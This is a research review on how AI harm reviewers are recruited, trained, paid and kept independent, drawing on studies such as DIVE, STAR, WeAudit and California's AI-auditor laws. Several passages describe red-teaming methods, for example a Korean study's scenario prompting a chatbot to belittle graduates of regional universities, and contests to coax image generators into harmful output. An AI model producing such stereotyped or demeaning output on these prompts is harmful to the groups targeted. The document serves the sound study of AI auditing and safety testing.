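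Belonging to a demographic group does not guarantee knowledge of a particular place or language. One prompt in DIVE mentions a food eaten by the Igbo people of Nigeria, and a Black rater in Ohio may know no more about it than a White rater there. DIVE's raters could at least answer "unsure" and give a lack of cultural context as the reason. The demographic categories were also broad. The "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians, and the "East Asian" group included people from the Middle East.

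A South Korean study shows how much experience and local knowledge can contribute. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had studied at universities outside the Seoul area, which Koreans disparagingly call *jibangdae*. Their task was red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a system into harmful output. One of them, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He told a chatbot to play such a parent, who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and then phones a friend to belittle the graduate. A tester who had never worked as a tutor there would probably not have thought of that scene.

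Most experiments have tested how reviewers' identity, which is easy to record, affects their judgments of offensive content. The results therefore apply more directly to chatbots and image generators than to welfare or hiring systems, where direct experience probably matters more.

### Matching reviewers to the groups concerned

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) treats membership of a group as a form of expertise. In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a language model. The researchers instructed some of them to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race, gender or combination of the two. Members of the targeted group usually judged these conversations, but the researchers also gave some to people outside the group for comparison.

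Insiders judged that the model had broken the rule in 45 percent of cases. The paper gives two figures for outsiders, 39 percent and 30 percent. The higher figure fits better with outsiders' separate rates for hate speech and stereotypes, both 41 percent, and suggests a gap of about six points. Insiders' rates were 50 percent for hate speech and 44 percent for stereotypes. The three-point difference on stereotypes could easily be due to chance. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

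Red-teamers from the targeted group carried out half of the attacks and succeeded about as often as outsiders, with no significant difference. But every red-teamer received instructions specifying which group to attack and which rule to break, so the experiment couldn't test whether insiders are better at thinking of harms that nobody has told them to look for.

### What the DIVE raters disagreed about

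In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues studied a similar question with a more evenly balanced sample of 637 raters, spread over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Each rater saw about 50 of 1,000 images, together with the prompts behind them. They rated on a five-point scale how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. The images came from a public contest to get image generators to produce harmful pictures from innocent-looking prompts. The researchers favoured images on which earlier raters had disagreed.

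The table shows roughly how likely a rater from the first group was to give a higher score than a rater from the second. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black and White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Gen Z (18–27) and Gen X (44 and over) | 0.503 | 0.502 |

A value of 0.57 means that in 100 random pairs of scores, with ties split evenly, the Black rater's score would be higher in 57 and the White rater's in 43. All these differences were statistically significant, but the age difference is too small to matter in practice.

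Combinations of traits were more informative than single traits. The researchers divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else, so a ratio above 1 means the members have a somewhat distinct view. The ratio was 1.04 for Gen Z raters and 1.12 for Black raters, but nearly 1.4 for Black Gen Z raters. A recruiter who fills separate quotas for age and ethnicity could still recruit no Black Gen Z raters.

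To see whether such differences would change a verdict, the researchers simulated small panels. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set and checked whether it crossed the threshold for "unsafe". Of the 450 images that involved bias, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters were each likely to flag 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would pass. That is 5 or 6 percent of a set chosen to be contentious. Changing the panel would not affect most verdicts, but a company that generates millions of images might still care about the few that changed.

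*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) had already compared the same ratings with those of experts trained in safety policy. Most of the experts judged about 25 percent of the images to be safe while the wider group judged those images unsafe, and disagreement was greatest over bias. This figure is a poor guide to how often experts miss harm in general, because the researchers had deliberately included many images that the experts had judged safe and the contest entrant had called unsafe. The experts had been the stricter group on an earlier set of chatbot conversations. The researchers also didn't know the experts' demographics, so they couldn't separate the effect of background from that of policy training.

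Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, used the same 637 raters to study the gap between harm to oneself and harm to others. On a scale from 0 to 4, White raters scored harm to others 0.34 points higher on average than harm to themselves, and Black raters only 0.14 points higher. The gap was 0.36 for men and 0.22 for women. The researchers tested whether women and non-White raters took the images more personally because many showed people like them. They removed 350 sexual or gender-related images and compared women with men again, then removed 200 images about race or nationality and compared non-White with White raters. The differences between the groups hardly changed, so women's higher scores did not come mainly from spotting insults to women, though many people imagine that lived experience works that way.

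Because all three papers analyse the same ratings, they amount to one experiment, and their agreement with one another is no extra confirmation.

### Why identity predicts so little

Other studies also find that demographic traits only weakly predict an individual's judgement. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 10 of 13 demographic and psychological traits significantly predicted how harmful people rated AI prompts, but together they explained only about 2 percent of the variation. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limited how much any trait could explain. People with more exposure to online toxicity gave higher ratings, which suggests that experience matters. *Who and What?* (2026) reports that the only rater traits that consistently predicted toxicity scores were attitudes to the particular post, such as whether the rater thought it should be removed. This finding is nearly circular,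 since people tend to want toxic posts removed.

Outsiders can overestimate harm as well as underestimate it. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Insiders can therefore also help keep content that outsiders would wrongly remove.

In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) suggest that one reason for the weak results is that people may have relevant experience but not think of it while they work through a list of items. They recruited 104 online annotators, half of whom had a relevant background, such as having migrated. Some annotators from each half first read a short scenario, discussed with a chatbot how it related to their own lives, and received a summary of what they had said. Everyone rated ten ambiguous posts about immigration,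 religion or gender.

Recruiting people for their background made no significant difference to the harm ratings. The preliminary conversation raised the average rating from 2.78 to 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 5. Its effect was larger among people the researchers had not recruited for relevant experience, who often drew on other parts of their lives, such as class or where they grew up. The conversation also lowered agreement between annotators, so it didn't simply push everyone towards the same answer. But the study was small, the posts were artificial and designed to divide readers, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. If the result holds up, an institution that recruits people for their experience and then gives them a checklist will lose much of the benefit of that experience.

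### A harm that only some reviewers notice

Small average differences can hide large differences over particular items. Suppose that 30 percent of reviewers from the affected group would recognise a certain harm, against 5 percent of other people, and that each reviewer works alone. Ten outsiders all miss it with probability 0.95^10, or 60 percent, which leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one notices. With six outsiders and four insiders, the chance rises to

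1 − 0.95^6 × 0.70^4 ≈ 0.82.

But the mixed panel still averages only 1.5 flags (6 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.30), far fewer than the six needed for a majority of ten.

| Panel of ten | Chance that at least one notices | Average number of flags | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten outsiders | 40% | 0.5 | under 0.01% |
| Nine outsiders, one insider | 56% | 0.75 | under 0.01% |
| Six outsiders, four insiders | 82% | 1.5 | 0.05% |
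| Ten insiders | 97% | 3 | 5% |

Under majority voting, then, even a panel of only insiders would dismiss this harm 95 percent of the time. An institution could recruit an ideal panel and lose nearly all the benefit by deciding this way. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that majority votes in tests of AI models can likewise erase the views of those most exposed to a harm.

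A panel could instead act on any single flag, but this would produce many false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless items, a panel of ten will wrongly flag 40 percent of them. Requiring two flags cuts this to 9 percent, but the mixed panel then catches the real harm only 47 percent of the time. A single flag is therefore better used to prompt a second review than to decide that an item is harmful.

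In STAR, two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If they were two or more points apart, a third person read both explanations and added their own rating and reasons, and the researchers kept all three. Written reasons are useful because a count of flags can't distinguish a rare insight from a misunderstanding. Some of DIVE's raters, for example, treated a distorted face as a sign of pain rather than a technical fault. Where the affected group has enough reviewers, it also makes sense to report their flags separately, so that an average doesn't hide a difference between 30 and 5 percent.

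The calculation assumes that the four insiders notice the harm independently of one another. If their lives were so similar that they would all notice it or all miss it, the mixed panel's chance would fall from 82 to 49 percent. The calculation also assumes a much wider gap between insiders and outsiders than the average differences in DIVE or STAR. If insiders noticed the harm 8 percent of the time instead of 30, the mixed panel would have a 47 percent chance, hardly better than ten outsiders. A mixed panel is most valuable for harms that few outsiders have the knowledge to notice, and nobody can say in advance how common these are.

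### Pay and distress

Reviewing takes time and work that an institution can easily overlook. DIVE's raters received $22.50 for a task that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. Kim, Lim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, and Munir and colleagues paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. Weidinger and colleagues paid for time spent, in line with local living wages, so that nobody had a reason to rush. When an organisation supplies the reviewers, its staff also do work, which goes unpaid unless the budget covers it. A researcher interviewed by Kim, Balloli and colleagues said that community organisations need payment for coordination as well as for their members' time.

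Compensating reviewers for distress is harder. The Korean red-teamers spent 45 minutes drawing out insults to people like themselves, and completed psychological questionnaires before and after. Their distress rose sharply (Cohen's d = 1.08, meaning the average rise was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes). They became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, though their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 said the session was too short, and in interviews participants described a sense of agency from protecting others. Everyone did the same task, so it isn't clear how much of the distress came from the insults rather than the effort. It also isn't clear how long the distress lasted, because the researchers measured it straight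 after the session.

The researchers warned applicants about the content, monitored participants, let them stop at any time on full pay, and offered a breathing exercise, a debriefing and details of free counselling. They also turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. This was a reasonable precaution, but it limits recruiting for lived experience, because a responsible organiser may exclude the people whom discrimination has hurt most. DIVE used a lighter safeguard that excludes nobody. It hid each image until the rater chose to see it, and it let raters skip images.

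Relying on familiar contacts also means asking the same people repeatedly. One interviewee in *RelAItionship Building* made cold calls partly to avoid "the same people with the same interests", and warned that a project can put an undue burden on a community group. The group may also get little in return, as three of the five interviewees reported that nonprofits were no longer using the algorithms built for them. The interviewees recommended long partnerships, in which a senior researcher maintains the relationship across several projects and the organisation gets something it needs, such as funding or better data. These partnerships spare people from explaining themselves to each new team, but do little to spread the work among more groups.

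### When one person speaks for a group

A small budget often pays for only one representative of each group. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) objects that two people in the same demographic group can read the same chatbot answer in opposite ways, and that income or another identity can add harms that the rest of the group doesn't face. DIVE supports the objection, since agreement among all raters was low (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and Black raters did not agree especially well with one another, even though they differed from everyone else. In the hypothetical panel, a lone insider would miss the harm 70 percent of the time, and the institution might then conclude that the group had no objection.

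The best remedy is to recruit several people from each group who differ in age, income and experience. This multiplies the cost and isn't always possible. Even Google DeepMind failed to find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as it wanted for STAR. A cheaper step is to ask reviewers for their own judgement and reasons rather than the view of "the community". When they disagree, the report should show how many took each view. It should also record who is missing and why, as Kim, Balloli and colleagues recommend after finding that several of their 37 projects had not recorded how they recruited anyone.

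## Training reviewers and giving them tools

People recruited for their experience still need to know enough about an AI system to test it and to describe the results so that somebody else can act on them. Legal training duties, such as those in the EU's AI Act, mainly concern staff who operate or oversee a system. Lay auditors depend on an organiser to give them examples, worksheets, prompts and software that help them carry out an audit.

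### What an untrained reviewer lacks

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) first watched people look for bias with very little help. They recruited 11 people aged 18 to 80 through the community sites Craigslist and Nextdoor, showed them a few examples of harmful images, and then asked them to test Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from a written prompt. Ten of the 11 had never used such a program.

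Beginners often don't know how much a result depends on the system and how much on what they typed, and reviewers who blame themselves for a fault are unlikely to report it. In a study of teachers in Hawaiʻi, *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026), some participants who saw a chatbot produce stereotypes or errors wondered whether they had worded the request badly.

The 11 beginners were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. One asked for "an African man and his car", suspected a bias in which objects the program showed with different people, and tried the prompt again with "in the U.S." and then "in Africa". But the ordinary interface showed images for only one prompt at a time, which made comparison awkward. All 11 welcomed a side-by-side view. Ten of them did not draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to.

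Reporting was the hardest task, and every participant struggled to say which part of an image was harmful and why. One participant compared images of "rich people" and "poor people" and noticed that the poor people all wore the same style of clothes, but could not explain what was wrong with that. Seven industry practitioners who already used outside testers said they needed to know what a tester saw, why it was harmful and to whom.

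A harm score alone contains none of this information and can also be unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reanalysed the PluriHarms ratings, in which 100 annotators scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They selected three pairs of prompts that asked for much the same thing in different words. In 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons, the same person's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

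Three pairs is a small sample, and the researchers decided which prompts were equivalent, so some annotators may have seen a real difference between them. The annotators also didn't rate identical prompts twice, so we can't tell how much of the change in ratings came from the wording and how much from carelessness. In another dataset, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

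Still, the instability was large enough that removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's judgement on 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so an institution probably can't avoid it by recruiting different people. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether training would help, but their results are a good reason to ask reviewers for comparisons and explanations as well as a score.

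### How WeAudit guides an audit

Deng and colleagues built the WeAudit website after watching the beginners. It divides an audit into six activities: exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying. Auditors can repeat these activities, because a comment on one person's report may give someone else an idea for a new test.

The auditor explores by typing a prompt. If she is stuck, she can open any of 50 worked examples that the researchers took from expert audits. One compares images of a politician giving a speech with images of a politician's secretary giving one. It explains why the difference may reinforce a stereotype about gender and occupation, then invites her to think of prompts whose results could harm her or people she cares about. The software favours examples on topics she hasn't yet reported and shows which groups and harms other auditors have covered least,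 so that auditors don't all test the same things.

The reviewer compares the results of two prompts side by side and can return to her earlier attempts in a sidebar. When she suspects a harm, she reflects on whom it might affect, then fills in a report on what she observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like with the problem fixed. Describing the fixed images often makes the complaint clearer, even if developers don't adopt her fix. She can also tick a box if the harm concerns her own identity or a community she knows, which gives developers some context without a full demographic questionnaire.

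The report then appears on a forum, where others can discuss it. Verifiers say whether the language is clear and whether they can understand why the reporter finds the result harmful, even if they disagree. This standard is sensible because it gives a report about an unfamiliar harm a better chance than a vote on whether the result is harmful would.

### What the auditors and practitioners gained

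Deng and colleagues tried the system with 45 students at an American university, from fields including engineering, design and public policy. The study lasted three weeks, but most of the work took place in one session, with a ten-minute introduction, 40 minutes of auditing, a survey and a group discussion. For the rest of the time the students could use the forum if they wished, and 17 of them left 62 comments. The researchers chose students to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an untried tool, so the study can't show how well the tool works for the people most proposals are meant to recruit.

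The students filed 164 reports, 74 percent of which compared different prompts. They spent 83 percent of their auditing time on the comparison page. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people." The student then noticed that the Pakistani images were of much worse quality and called this unfair.

Students who looked at more worked examples also filed more reports for each prompt they tried (r = 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This doesn't prove that the examples helped, because keen students may do more of both. The correlation also doesn't measure how many of the reports were correct. Many of the heaviest users submitted close variations on the examples. Although the software was designed to spread attention, 69 percent of the tags for affected groups were race or gender.

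The researchers paid 84 people on an online panel to verify the reports. On average, 80 percent of a report's verifiers said they could understand why its author saw a harm, though dozens of reports remained hard to interpret. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood the harm but most verifiers did not. The researchers suspect that these authors belonged to marginalised groups with few members among the verifiers. If so, majority voting can lead reviewers to overlook unfamiliar harms at this stage too.

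Ten industry practitioners then reviewed the system and the reports. All thought the reports helped them understand the harms and how to act on them, and they particularly valued the explanations of who was affected. Some wanted a severity rating. They also expected to need software for summarising large numbers of reports. Several said they would prioritise findings that surprised other users, and one reasoned that such findings might attract media attention. Deng and colleagues worry that this puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed.

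The practitioners also saw a difficulty in deciding how to pay auditors. Students tried about five sets of prompts for every report, and some who filed few reports produced unusually valuable ones. Paying per report would penalise these careful auditors, but paying for time could reward people who only pretend to explore. The practitioners were imagining how they would use findings about somebody else's product, so their responses do not show what a company would do with the reports.

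### Adding AI assistants

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) added three AI assistants to a process similar to WeAudit's, which did not use AI to help auditors. The first suggested tests, the second read the conversation and flagged possible failures, and the third drafted the report. The auditor could edit or reject the assistants' work.

In February 2026, 71 students, most of them new to such testing, examined a shopping chatbot for 12 minutes with the assistants and 12 minutes without. About half started with each version, so that practice would not favour either. On average, 4.0 percent of a student's tests produced a failure without the assistants, compared with 14.2 percent with them. Across all students, 11 of 248 tests produced a failure without the assistants and 51 of 310 did with them. Thirty students did better with the assistants, six did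 worse, and the other 35 found no failures either way.

These figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because the students judged for themselves whether a test had succeeded. When they used the assistants, they made that judgement after software had pointed out possible failures. They may have provoked more failures, noticed more of them, or become more willing to call something a failure. Park and colleagues recommend that future studies use experts who don't know which version produced each conversation.

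The students left much of the later work to the software. The second assistant flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, and the students chose the same category of failure in 96 percent of those cases. They didn't accept all its verdicts, since they counted only 51 attempts as successes, but they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. Reports had a median length of 52 words with the assistants and 16 without, so an organisation that judged reports by their length would credit auditors for text the software wrote.

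Besides well-written reports, four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to be able to repeat a successful test after a repair and to know whether the assistants' methods were up to date. An auditor's tools therefore need checking too, which adds to the work that automation was supposed to reduce.

Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found similar problems with *Vipera*, a tool for auditing large sets of AI-generated images. It breaks the images into objects and attributes, shows how often each occurs, and uses AI to label the images and suggest what to examine next. Twenty students and four expert auditors each used three versions, beginning with a plain one and ending with the full tool. Many noticed that the AI had mislabelled images, but only about half tried to correct the labels, and many ended up trusting the wrong results. A few also criticised the labels in their reports as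 if the image generator had produced them, even though a tutorial had explained the difference.

### Measuring audits and measuring satisfaction

Auditors can think a tool improves their work when it doesn't. Huang and colleagues' participants rated their own performance significantly higher with the full version of Vipera than with the plain one. They also examined more aspects of the images but saved less evidence, 0.8 charts or images per prompt instead of 1.2. Saved items are a crude measure of insight, and participants had less left to discover by their third session, so the tool may not have caused the drop.

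| Study | Comparison | Audit work | Participants' opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | None | Counted reports and checked their clarity | Most found the report form helpful |
| Huang and colleagues | Same people with plain and guided versions | More aspects examined, less evidence saved | Higher self-rated performance |
| Park and colleagues | Same people with and without assistants | Wider range of tests, more self-judged successes | Suggestions helped some and constrained others |

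None of the three studies directly measured learning. To do that, researchers would have to test how well people audit unaided before and after training, preferably on a new system. Deng and colleagues sent a follow-up survey after four months to the 37 students who had agreed to further contact, and 17 replied. Fifteen of them said the session had changed their awareness of AI bias, and about half said they had since looked for bias in daily life. This is encouraging, but students who enjoyed the session were probably more likely to reply, and greater awareness doesn't necessarily make someone a better auditor.

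Park and colleagues report a more suggestive result. Tests that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 percent of the time when the assistants were available and 4.4 percent when they were not. Some students said the suggestions had taught them how to write their own tests. But the software was still flagging failures in the sessions with assistants, so the difference may come from the students' judgements rather than their skill.

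### Graded roles and disagreement in Hawaiʻi

WeAudit gives every auditor the same tasks. Zhao and colleagues argue that this may not suit a community whose members' knowledge varies widely. In March 2025 they held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on Oʻahu. Fifteen of the educators had already used AI in their teaching. Hawaiʻi requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture.

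The researchers showed participants a maths puzzle about picking pineapples, which a chatbot had written for children in Honolulu. Most found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawaiʻi, but some saw no bias. Participants in one workshop had never heard of the *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they could not notice that an AI-generated picture of one was wrong. A Native Hawaiian participant in another workshop predicted that teachers newly arrived from the mainland would use the picture "without thinking twice".

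Zhao and colleagues therefore propose graded levels of involvement. Newcomers would start by flagging doubtful outputs and comparing them with earlier reports. More experienced members of the community would review the flags and explain any problems with the outputs. Newcomers would take on harder tasks after watching experts and showing reliable judgement. Each community would decide how to divide the work. For example, it might let newcomers check facts and leave questions of interpretation, or the most serious harms, to experts.

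When reviewers disagree, the system would keep their reasons and show other interpretations and past judgments of similar cases. This suits material such as *moʻolelo*, traditional Hawaiian stories that vary from one teacher to another. Participants wanted to know who had written a source and who had taught that person, because they couldn't tell from a citation alone whether to trust the source. But Zhao and colleagues warn against treating every dispute as a difference of perspective. A history that leaves out the harm done to Hawaiians is wrong, and presenting it as one viewpoint among several would understate the error.

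The teachers also had a different purpose from WeAudit's designers. They wanted to decide whether a lesson was fit for their pupils, or whether to use AI for it at all, and they seldom talked about changing the AI companies' products. Their reports would therefore be useful even if no developer read them.

Graded roles seem a reasonable way to use scarce expertise without excluding beginners, but somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. Participants in one workshop favoured oversight by state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred each school to decide for itself. The few people with deep cultural knowledge could also end up with most of the difficult work. Zhao and colleagues did not test their design, so it isn't clear whether graded roles would produce better judgements or only give the highest-ranked reviewers more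 influence.

### Whether training dulls the outside view

Training could also weaken the outside perspective for which an institution recruited a reviewer. Medical researchers have argued about this for years. *EUPATI and Patients in Medicines Research and Development* describes a paradox set out by Ives and colleagues. Researchers involve patients for their outside perspective, but patients need training to contribute fully, and the training may "tame" their views until they resemble those of professionals.

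In interviews for *A little more conversation please?*, a study of patient involvement in clinical trials, some researchers said that experienced contributors had adopted a "researcher mind set" and become less like other patients. *Epistemic justice in public involvement and engagement* reports that members of the public learned to tell only the "relevant" parts of their stories. Doing so may be ordinary courtesy in a busy meeting, but the researchers' agenda largely determines what seems relevant, and a harm that nobody expected could easily seem irrelevant.

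Untrained contributors also cause difficulties. One researcher in the clinical-trial interviews recalled a patient who was preoccupied with improving their own care. Training doesn't have to make people deferential. *Co-producing public involvement training with members of the public and research organisations* cites evidence that it can give them the confidence to criticise. In *Patient and public involvement in data collection for health services research*, lay observers learned to collect data. Both the observers and the researchers working with them thought the observers had added a different perspective, though it was hard to keep them from becoming insiders.

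The objection can also be unfair to reviewers. *Contributors are representative, as long as they agree* notes earlier criticism of the contradictory demand that public contributors understand research yet remain "lay". An institution that dislikes a finding could dismiss an untrained reviewer as ignorant and a trained one as unrepresentative.

Most of this medical evidence is participants' opinions of the projects they took part in. A better test would randomly choose which members of an affected group to train, have them all review the same system, and count the valid harms that only the trained or only the untrained reviewers found. The studies of AI auditing did not do this either, but they offer some evidence about which kinds of help narrow people's attention.

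Giving reviewers a list of known harms seems riskier than teaching them a method, such as changing one word in a prompt and comparing the results, because the list tells them which harms to look for. Two of the 11 beginners in Deng and colleagues' study read only the first few examples and then mostly tested variations on them. A practitioner had seen testers at work do the same. *Queering the Audits* acknowledges that its worksheets may have led separate groups to similar findings.

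With AI suggestions, students in Park and colleagues' study each tried more kinds of test, but more of them tried the same ones. Each student tried 3.3 kinds on average with the assistants, up from 2.5, and the typical kind attracted about 21 students instead of 10. As a group, the students had already covered every kind without help. Six students said that the suggestions had limited their own ideas.

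Preparation can also make reviewers less alike. Munir and colleagues did this with preliminary conversations that prompted people to use what they already knew, without showing them what others had found.

Organisers could therefore ask reviewers to examine a system and write down their first impressions before they see any examples or AI suggestions. This would take longer, and WeAudit's students already needed over 12 minutes to file a first report even with examples. One expert auditor who tried Vipera thought that starting with the plain version had helped him. He said that if he had started with the AI's guidance, he would probably have relied on it and missed what he learned by looking at the images himself. But all 24 participants started with the plain version, so the study can't show whether the order made a difference.

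## Keeping reviewers independent and giving them access

Even a well-trained reviewer can produce a misleading audit if the company she is reviewing decides what she sees or whether anyone reads her report. Reviewers need to be independent of the company, but they also need information that often only the company has. Many disputes about AI auditors come from the difficulty of getting both.

### The parts of independence

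A reviewer's independence depends partly on having no job with the company and owning none of its shares. People often call a reviewer independent for these reasons, and the FDA screens its patient representatives for such financial conflicts. Independence also depends on who selects, pays and can dismiss the reviewer, who sets the standard and who controls publication. How an audit begins usually determines these arrangements.

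| | Company hires the auditor | Public body assigns the auditor | Outsider starts uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The company | The public body | The auditor |
| Who pays | The company | Taxpayers, or companies through a common fund | The auditor's employer, donors or grants |
| Who sets the standard | The company and the auditor, unless a law does | The law or the public body | The auditor |
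| Who controls publication | Usually the company, by contract | The public body | The auditor, at some legal risk |
| Who can dismiss | The company | The public body | Funders, by withdrawing money |
| Access to internal data | What the company allows | What the law compels | Usually none |

A single restriction can be enough to spoil an audit. HireVue's auditor may have reached its conclusion freely, but HireVue had already excluded facial analysis from the audit. An auditor who finds serious bias does the public little good if a confidentiality clause lets the company keep the report secret.

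Affected people can depend on the institution under review in ways that conflict-of-interest rules seldom address. A benefit claimant who reviews a welfare agency's software relies on that agency for her income, and a warehouse worker who reviews his employer's scheduling program could lose his job. Both have reason to fear writing a critical report, even though neither would profit from a favourable one. They would be safer reporting anonymously or through a union or community organisation, provided the organisation doesn't depend on the institution for money.

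### When the company picks its auditor

An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a company renews an auditor's yearly contract 90 percent of the time after a favourable report and 60 percent of the time after a critical one. With no limit on renewals, an auditor who always writes favourable reports can expect nine more contracts (0.9 ÷ 0.1), and one who always writes critical reports can expect 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4), a difference of 7.5 years' fees. If a rule allows only two renewals, the expected numbers are 1.71 and 0.96, and the difference falls to three quarters of one year's fee. These figures are invented, but they show why the limited terms that Laux recommends could matter as much as a ban on owning shares. A reputation for leniency may also lose an auditor work, but only if clients want a credible report more than a favourable one.

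The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants hired and paid their own environmental auditors. For about half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution.

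The experiment changed selection, payment and checking together, and in the second year it also rewarded accuracy, so it can't show which change mattered most. It also concerned chimney readings, which a second person can repeat, whereas two honest auditors may disagree about whether a hiring program is fair.

Reviewers who are independent of the company often have less access. A hired auditor may see training data, internal tests and customer complaints, while an outsider usually has to infer a system's behaviour from its outputs. Sometimes a customer can supply information that the developer won't. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues got their data from a hospital that used the algorithm, and needed nothing from its manufacturer.

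A law could also require companies to open their systems to auditors they don't control. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed part of this in June 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditing, describes the proposal. Evaluators with no financial interest in a developer would read its unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and question the developer. They would then publish a review, in which they would generally be free to criticise as long as they protected confidential information. The government or a common fund could pay them. This would give the company less control over payment and publication, but the developer would still engage its own evaluator. The proposal also concerns catastrophic risks, so it would do little for someone a hiring program had wrongly rejected.

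### What auditors want and what Raji proposes

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed the field of algorithm auditing for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful AI. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithm audits or was directly relevant to them, collected 152 survey responses and interviewed 10 industry leaders. They concluded that audits were so poorly defined that a company's claim to have had one was hard to verify, and that such claims could make harm worse.

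They first recommend requiring the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards. They also want companies to tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them, and auditors to disclose their main findings for peer review. Audits should consider real-world harm, partly through a standard way of reporting incidents, and should directly involve the people most likely to be harmed. Finally, they recommend formally evaluating auditors and possibly accrediting them.

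The survey is good evidence of the obstacles auditors face, but weaker evidence that these remedies would work, because most respondents had a stake in the field and compulsory audits would bring auditors more business. Accreditation could also undermine the involvement of affected people. If only accredited professionals can audit, a tenants' association may have to persuade one of them to take up its concerns.

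Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the study, developed some of these ideas in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which draws on audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation. It proposes a national system to collect reports of harm, so that auditors could decide where to look, and an audit oversight board to vet auditors, set standards for them and check their work. It also proposes that the law require companies to give approved auditors access, so that auditors would not need to please a company to get in.

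Access, vetting and incident reporting depend on one another. Companies would resist opening their systems to unvetted auditors, and vetted auditors without incident reports might test for the wrong harms. Incident reporting also gives affected people a role that requires no training. But people can only report harms they notice, which is a strong reason to combine incident reporting with the notices the Algorithmic Justice League recommends.

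American accounting has an oversight board of this kind. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from it. The board inspects audit firms, but companies still choose and pay their own auditors. An AI board on the same model would therefore reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

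### California's two laws on AI auditors

California has adopted part of this design. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a special status for auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both.

The registry law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the agency to open the registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Auditors will have to list the laws they audit under, any certifications they hold and the standards they apply. The public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors who break the rules.

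The second law, set out in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations". An organisation will have to show that it can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical expertise and manages its conflicts of interest. But no company has to hire one, because the law expressly doesn't make an audit a condition of developing or using AI in California.

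Both laws let the company choose and pay its auditor. AB 1405 bars auditors with a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, but reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a relationship. SB 813 allows payment at market rates if it doesn't depend on the result. Under AB 1405, auditors may not assess their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job with the company that carried material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

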